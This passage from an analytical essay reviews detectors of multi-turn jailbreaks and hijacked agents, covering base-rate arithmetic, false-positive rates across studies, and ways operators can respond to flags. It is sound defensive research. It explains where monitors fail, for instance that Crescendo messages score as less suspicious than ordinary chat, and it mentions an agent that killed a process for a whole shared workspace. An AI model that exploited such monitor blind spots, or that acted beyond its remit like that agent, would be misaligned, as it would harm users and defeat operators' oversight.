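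What counts as "uniform" also depends on the features. Suppose benign path lengths are spread evenly between 1 and 10. If a developer uses the logarithm of path length instead, the density at length L becomes proportional to L, so a path of length 1 appears ten times as rare as a path of length 10. The two features contain the same information, but the second would lead a benign-only detector to flag short conversations. Choosing a representation therefore means guessing where attacks will be, even if the developer has never looked at one.

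Benign data can support the first premise for a narrow service, and the fourth as long as that service's users don't change. The second and third premises are about attacks, so no amount of benign data can establish them.

An operator can at least make the guess explicit. Steinwart and colleagues' method allows any μ that one can sample from, so the operator could replace the uniform distribution with artificial escalating conversations and train a classifier to separate them from real benign ones. Their framework also gives a measure of performance that needs no real attacks, a weighted average of two errors:

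(share of benign data flagged + ρ × share of μ accepted) ÷ (1 + ρ)

A low value means the detector separates benign conversations from the artificial ones. Whether it would catch a real attacker depends on how closely the artificial conversations resemble real attacks, and checking the resemblance requires real attacks.

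## False alarms on ordinary conversations

When nearly all conversations are harmless, even a false-positive rate of 2% or 3% produces far more false alarms than real ones. The rate can also be much higher in use than in testing, because users have kinds of conversation that the developers didn't test.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 are attacks. Kulkarni's best detector, with a detection rate of 89.4% and a false-positive rate of 2.4%, would raise

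- 100 × 0.894 ≈ 89 true alarms
- 999,900 × 0.024 ≈ 24,000 false alarms

About one alarm in 270 would be real. The share of alarms that are real is the detector's precision. If π is the share of conversations that are attacks, then

precision = π × detection rate ÷ (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

The next table applies this to the same detector. The last column gives the false-positive rate at which half the alarms would be real.

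| Attacks among all conversations | Precision | False-positive rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97.4% | 89.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 80.5% | 9.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 27.3% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.6% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.009% |

Catching every attack would add only 11 true alarms per million conversations, so nearly all the possible improvement has to come from lowering the false-positive rate. Few studies could measure a rate as low as 0.009%. A detector that raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless conversations could still have a false-positive rate as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.009% would take about 33,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms. Setting a conformal threshold that strict requires at least 11,000 stored harmless conversations.

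The figure of 100 attacks per million is an assumption, and most operators don't know their own attack rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against impersonation, therefore recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of attack rates. It also points out that AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common attacks are, would hide the problem.

Detectors usually look much better in published tests than they would in ordinary use, where attacks are rarer. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read the records of AI agents' actions. In the test sets that also included normal samples, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total, and no evaluation varied that share. One of the paper's own detectors had a respectable AUROC of 0.879,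 but with attacks in 2% of sessions its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each true one. With attacks in 0.1% of sessions, the same error rates imply a precision of 0.4%.

The kind of harmless session also affects precision. When Abbasi and colleagues varied only the share of harmless sessions that were designed to be confusing, precision at the 2% attack rate ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. An operator therefore needs to know how often users do harmless things that look suspicious, as well as how often they attack.

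Prompt-injection classifiers have the same problem. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), the better of two classifiers had a precision of 89.3% when one input in ten was an injection, and 7.0% when one in 1,000 was.

Checking a conversation at every turn creates more chances for a false alarm. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested a rule that flags the whole conversation if any turn is flagged. The baseline classifier flagged every conversation, harmful or harmless. The paper's own detector flagged 51.2% of the harmless conversations when it scored each message alone and 22.0% when it scored each message together with the user's earlier ones. Including the earlier messages also helped it miss fewer attacks. The percentages are rough because they appear to come from only 82 harmless conversations.

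### From synthetic conversations to WildChat

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, by Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, shows that the false-positive rate an operator measures on one set of harmless conversations can be very different on another.

Sheta and colleagues tested GradSafe, a detector that uses the target model's gradients. A gradient measures how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect the probability of a given output. GradSafe pairs the user's text with the compliant reply "Sure" and computes the gradient for that reply. Harmful prompts tend to give similar gradients, so GradSafe scores a prompt by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the average gradient for known unsafe prompts. To score a conversation, Sheta and colleagues applied GradSafe to each run of up to three consecutive user messages and kept the highest score.

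The attacks were 537 jailbreak conversations written by people, and the target model was Llama 3.1 8B. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the first set of harmless conversations, which covered cooking, travel and similar subjects. The second set came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The last column uses the threshold chosen on Gemini's synthetic conversations.

| Harmless conversations | AUROC | False-positive rate |
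|---|---|---|
| 183 synthetic | 0.98 | 8.7% |
| 2,000 from WildChat | 0.76 | 90.9% |

The two sets differ in length as well as realism. Most of the synthetic conversations had just two turns, while Sheta and colleagues matched the WildChat ones to the attacks in length. A longer conversation has more runs of three messages, so its highest score will tend to be higher even if nothing in it is suspicious. Length may therefore explain some of the drop in AUROC. The WildChat sample also contained some jailbreak templates and role-play tests, so a few of the flags counted as false positives were probably correct, but these are unlikely to explain more than a small part of the 90.9%.

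Choosing a new threshold on WildChat would bring the false-positive rate back down, but the detector would catch fewer attacks. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it caught 40% of them. Scoring each message on its own did better, catching 51% and reaching an AUROC of 0.81.

GradSafe needs unsafe prompts for its reference gradient, so these results bear more on calibration than on benign-only methods. Kulkarni's detector, which also learned from labelled attacks, failed in the same way, flagging 99.1% of real harmless conversations. A benign-only detector would probably be more prone to this failure, because its definition of "ordinary" comes entirely from benign data.

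The results on Crescendo are worse, and choosing a new threshold can't fix them. Sheta and colleagues ran automated Crescendo attacks and kept the 149 that succeeded, which averaged about three user messages. Against WildChat, the AUROC was 0.50 for single messages, which is no better than chance, and 0.31 for runs of three, which means ordinary conversations usually scored as more dangerous than the attacks. Llama Guard 3 did even worse on single messages, with an AUROC of 0.14. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the harmless conversations, it caught none of the attacks.

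Neither detector saw the model's replies, where the harmful material in a Crescendo attack builds up. This is a serious limitation, and Llama Guard is designed to read replies as well. Sheta and colleagues also found that the attacker's messages were neutral and formal, while real users can be emotional or bring up sensitive subjects. An operator who wants to stop an attack before the model answers can check only the latest user message and the earlier conversation, and in this attack the user's messages looked less suspicious than ordinary chat.

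One of their attempted repairs is relevant to geometric detectors in general. They estimated the directions in which benign gradients vary and removed them before scoring, hoping that what remained would indicate an attack. On a small sample, the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.70. This suggests that some of the directions in which harmless conversations vary also distinguish attacks.

The effect of context also depended on the target model. Scoring more messages together made detection worse on Llama. On Qwen 2.5 7B, scoring all the user's messages together worked best, but the AUROC was only 0.59. The threshold set using Llama and the synthetic conversations flagged 39% to 83% of the WildChat conversations on Qwen, depending on how many messages were scored together.

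### Unfamiliar questions

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) examines what happens when harmless users bring up a new subject. Its detectors protect models that accept both images and text.

The researchers first tried two simple benign-only detectors on the hidden states of LLaVA, an open-weight model. They fitted both detectors to 414 harmless examples, then tested them on about 100 more from the same collection and on attacks from three other collections. Nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.964 and Mahalanobis distance had 0.994, both close to the perfect score of 1.

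A second test added two kinds of harmless input that JailDAM, the autoencoder-based detector, had not seen: questions about medical images and plain text instructions. The simple detectors did not go through this test, so it doesn't show how far their near-perfect results would have fallen, though JailDAM is also a benign-only detector.

| JailDAM's test | AUROC | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
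| Familiar harmless inputs | 0.913 | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| With unfamiliar harmless inputs added | 0.706 | 56.9% | 94.5% |

Adding harmless inputs lowers precision even if the false-positive rate stays the same, so the AUROC is the fairer comparison. JailDAM went wrong on the medical questions, such as those about X-rays, because it treats inputs with high reconstruction errors as anomalous. These questions had an average error of 0.166, slightly above the 0.158 for attacks, while familiar harmless inputs averaged 0.099. The text instructions also had low errors.

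The proposed remedy is to compare each input with known attacks as well as with benign examples:

score = distance to the nearest benign group − distance to the nearest malicious group

Suppose a medical question is 9 units from the nearest benign group and 14 from the nearest malicious one, while a jailbreak is 9 units from the benign group and 4 from the malicious one. A benign-only detector gives both a score of 9. The contrastive score subtracts the malicious distance from the benign distance, giving −5 for the medical question and 5 for the jailbreak, so a threshold of 0 separates them. This score acts as a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio in the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

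The remedy needs labels at nearly every stage. The researchers used 1,000 benign and 1,000 malicious examples to train a small network to separate the two classes, and used the same examples as the comparison groups. They chose the best layers using pairs of harmless and harmful prompts with almost identical wording, and set the threshold on labelled data. The final test included a type of attack left out of training.

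These are averages over 20 runs for the contrastive detectors that use hidden states, at the layer with the lowest false-positive rate:

| Detector | Target model | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | – | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM, contrastive version | – | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| Mahalanobis, contrastive | LLaVA | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| Nearest neighbours, contrastive | LLaVA | 94.1% | 10.1% |
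| Mahalanobis, contrastive | Qwen2.5-VL | 98.2% | 24.2% |
| Nearest neighbours, contrastive | Qwen2.5-VL | 96.1% | 17.8% |

The contrastive score clearly helped, but for JailDAM, at the chosen threshold, it mainly raised the detection rate and barely changed the false-positive rate. Even the lowest false-positive rate in the table would mean about 100,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. The researchers suggest that an operator could choose a stricter threshold, such as one with a false-positive rate below 1%, but they don't report detection rates at that level.

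Both contrastive detectors, trained on known attacks but no escalation examples, failed to detect escalation attacks from SafeMTData. Adding five to ten escalation examples to the training data improved detection dramatically. An operator who can collect ten realistic escalation attacks should probably train on them.

### How one detector flagged everyone and no one

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, report false-positive rates from 0% to 100% for detectors built on the same signals. Their framework, Conversational Risk Accumulation, tracks how far a conversation has drifted from its original purpose, how much sensitive information the model has disclosed about people and organisations, and whether the model is refusing less often.

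One version adds the three signals using fixed weights. Another feeds them, along with some other features, to a small neural network trained on labelled conversations. A modified version of the network is also discouraged during training from encoding which family of attack a conversation belongs to, so that it can't rely on the wording of one family.

Mishra and colleagues usually set the threshold to catch 90% of the attacks in a benchmark, then measured false positives on harmless conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats shared by users. CRA-Bench is their own synthetic benchmark.

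| Detector | Source of the threshold | Threshold | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | CoSafe | 0.018 | 100% |
| Weighted sum | CRA-Bench, first version | 0.994 | 0% |
| Network | CRA-Bench, three attack families | 0.643 | 20% |
| Network | CRA-Bench, five attack families | 0.509 | 80% |
| Modified network | CRA-Bench, three attack families | 0.697 | 0% |
| Modified network | CRA-Bench, five attack families | 0.476 | 100% |
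| Modified network | ShareGPT | 0.492 | 0% |

Conversation length confounds the result in the first row. In CoSafe, every escalation attack has three user turns, and everything in the comparison group has one. A conversation with one turn cannot drift, so the comparison group scored almost zero. A threshold of 0.018 therefore separated the two groups, but it also flagged all 120 ShareGPT conversations in that test, since they all had more than one turn.

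The 0% in the second row is not impressive either. The paper lists the same threshold, 0.994, for the weighted sum and the network, although each was supposed to have its own. A weighted sum of these signals would rarely get that high, so it probably flagged no harmless conversations because it flagged almost nothing.

In the last two rows, the modified network flagged every ShareGPT conversation at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492, so all the conversations must have scored within a range of about 0.016. A small change in how users write, or an update to the encoder, could move the whole group across the threshold.

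Mishra and colleagues recommend the last row for deployment because the modified network reportedly caught 100% of the benchmark attacks at that threshold. But they also report that it caught 90% at the lower threshold of 0.476. Raising the threshold can't catch more of the same attacks, so at least one of these results must be wrong. They also measured the 0% false-positive rate on the same 1,000 conversations they used to choose the threshold. Even zero false alarms on 1,000 new conversations would be consistent with a true rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million.

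Setting the threshold on real conversations is still better than setting it on synthetic ones. In another test, Mishra and colleagues applied the ordinary network, with its CRA-Bench threshold, to 750 attacks from CoSafe and 222 harmless ShareGPT conversations, all with three user turns. The AUROC was 0.919, so the network usually scored attacks higher than harmless conversations. But the threshold, which was meant to catch 90% of attacks, caught only 20.7%, with a false-positive rate of 1.8%. Lowering it enough to catch 90% raised the false-positive rate to 16.2%.

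The weighted sum comes closer to working without labelled attacks, since its default weights are set by hand. On a similar test with conversations of equal length, its AUROC was 0.083, so harmless conversations nearly always scored higher than attacks. The cause is probably the information signal, which rises whenever a conversation mentions many people and places. Mishra and colleagues instead blame drift, arguing that ordinary users change subject more than attackers do, but drift alone had an AUROC of 0.616 on almost the same data.

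### Reports from companies

The data company Snowflake has published results from reviewing its detector's flags on real work. The detector looks for dangerous activity in the records of AI agents, including attempts to misuse an agent over many steps. It uses language models to judge what the agent did, so it isn't a benign-only detector. These are the results for 610 flagged sessions:

| Outcome of the review | Sessions | Share |
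|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Possible | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Most of the authorised work was activity that resembles an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Snowflake warns that these figures don't measure accuracy in production, partly because the reviewers used a conservative standard. The figures also don't give a false-positive rate, because that requires knowing how many harmless sessions the detector didn't flag. They do show how much harmless activity reviewers have to read through when precision is low.

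A rewritten version of Snowflake's post describes a two-stage system. A light model screens every session, and a stronger one examines the flagged sessions using extra information, such as the user's role and permissions. In a trial on about 12,000 sessions from engineering staff, the system flagged three people. One case was real: an agent had terminated a process for everyone in a shared workspace. The other two were false alarms caused by ordinary software development that resembled network mapping. In regular use, the system flags fewer than 0.2% of about 18,000 daily sessions, or at most 36 a day, which a small team could review.

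In another trial, the participants were staff whose job was to test systems by attacking them. The first assessment found risky activity by every participant, but the system raised no alerts once it took their authorisation into account. A public chatbot usually has no record of its users' jobs or permissions, so it can't check whether someone asking about overdoses is a nurse.

The security company Sophos was looking for malicious command lines, the typed instructions that control a computer, among about 50 million different ones a day. Anomaly detection often produces too many false positives for this job, so Sophos stopped treating anomalies as suspected attacks and used them to find unusual harmless commands.

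Its researchers ran three anomaly detectors on each day's commands, removed near-duplicates and had a language model label the remaining anomalies as benign or malicious. Human analysts checked a week of the results and found that the benign labels were almost always right. The researchers then added the benign anomalies to the training data of an ordinary classifier.

| Original training data | Test AUROC before | Test AUROC after |
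|---|---|---|
| Labels from several sources | 0.614 | 0.894 |
| Labels from fixed rules | 0.707 | 0.769 |

The test used commands from investigations of real incidents. On commands from the three weeks after the training period, the same classifiers had an AUROC of at least 0.997 even before the change, so this easier test would have left almost no room to show an improvement. The method was less successful when it used only a sample of the commands, raising the first classifier's AUROC to 0.806 but leaving the second's practically unchanged.

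This approach takes advantage of the rarity of attacks. If nearly all anomalies are harmless, an anomaly detector is good for finding unusual harmless cases that developers would otherwise leave out of their data. An operator could do the same with conversations by having someone review the strangest ones and add the harmless ones to the reference set. The reviewer would have to recognise escalation, though, to keep attacks out of it.

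### Responding to a flag

How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on whether each alarm leads to a blocked conversation, a second automated check or human review.

Blocking acts quickly, before the model answers, but every mistake harms the user. In the example with 100 attacks per million conversations, the service would refuse about 24,000 harmless users to stop 89 attackers. If blocking always works, it is better than doing nothing only when letting one attack through is at least 268 times as bad as refusing one harmless user. Giving help with a biological weapon may be that bad, but writing a paragraph of profanity hardly is. Users with unusual jobs or interests would also be refused repeatedly, because their conversations would keep looking unusual.

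A second check can be slower and use more computation than the first because it handles only a small share of the traffic. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model took an average of 3.9 seconds to judge an input, compared with 0.04 seconds for a small classifier. At that speed, the language model would take about 1,080 hours to judge a million conversations one after another, but only 26 hours to judge the roughly 24,000 that were flagged. Each wrongly flagged user would wait about four seconds for the second check.

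However, the second check has to be very accurate. Even if it recognised every attack, it could wrongly confirm only about 0.37% of the false alarms for half of the final alarms to be real. In Lan and colleagues' main test, the language model wrongly flagged 13.0% of harmless inputs and missed 17.1% of attacks. If those rates applied to the flagged conversations, about 3,100 false alarms and 74 true ones would remain. The real result could be worse if both checks tend to make the same mistakes.

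A second check also cannot recover an attack that the first one allowed through with a low score. Lan and colleagues tested systems in which a classifier allowed inputs with low scores, blocked those with high scores and sent the uncertain ones to a language model. One of the classifiers gave the attacks it missed an average probability of only 1.1%, so their scores did not mark them as uncertain. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the systems had to send on more than 91.8% of all inputs. At that setting they also wrongly blocked 41% to 46% of harmless inputs, because the language model's threshold was chosen to catch nearly every attack. The test set was 88% attacks, so the share of inputs sent on would be different on ordinary traffic. A well-written Crescendo message is the sort of input that a first check would give a low score and allow through.

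Lan and colleagues also use an illustrative set of costs that helps with deciding when to use a second check. A wrong block costs 1, a missed attack costs 100 and a review costs 0.5. If p is the probability that a conversation is an attack and the review is always right, the expected costs are

- allow: 100p
- block: 1 − p
- review: 0.5

Review has the lowest expected cost when p is between 0.5% and 50%. In the example, a flagged conversation has a 0.37% probability of being an attack, so at these costs the operator should ignore the alarm. If a missed attack cost 1,000 instead, allowing the conversation would cost 3.7 on average, and review would be well worthwhile. The decision therefore depends on how harmful the request could be, which an anomaly score doesn't measure.

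Human review takes more labour than any other option. At five minutes each, the alarms in the example would take about 2,000 hours to read, or more than 22 hours for each real attack. Reviewers would also read the private conversations of about 24,000 people who had done nothing wrong. Review usually comes too late to stop an attack that takes only a few turns, but a reviewer can still suspend the account or label the conversation to improve the detector.

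Operators can also respond in milder ways. Mishra and colleagues recommend starting with a warning and a question about what the user wants, then adding confirmation steps, then switching to a more cautious model, and ending the session only if the risk persists. The early steps barely inconvenience harmless users, so more false alarms are tolerable. But they also do less to stop an attacker, who can lie about what they want. Switching to a more cautious model looks more useful because it doesn't depend on an honest answer, but it would give many harmless users worse help.

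Another way to reduce false alarms is to check only conversations where an attack could do serious damage. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* gives the example of calling someone back before a large money transfer, where more false alarms may be acceptable than when blocking routine calls. Precision can also improve, because attacks may be more common in the conversations that are checked. Suppose 1% of the million conversations involve a dangerous subject or a powerful tool, and these include 90 of the 100 attacks. A detector with the same error rates, applied only to those 10,000 conversations, would raise about 80 true alarms and 240 false ones, so one alarm in four would be real.
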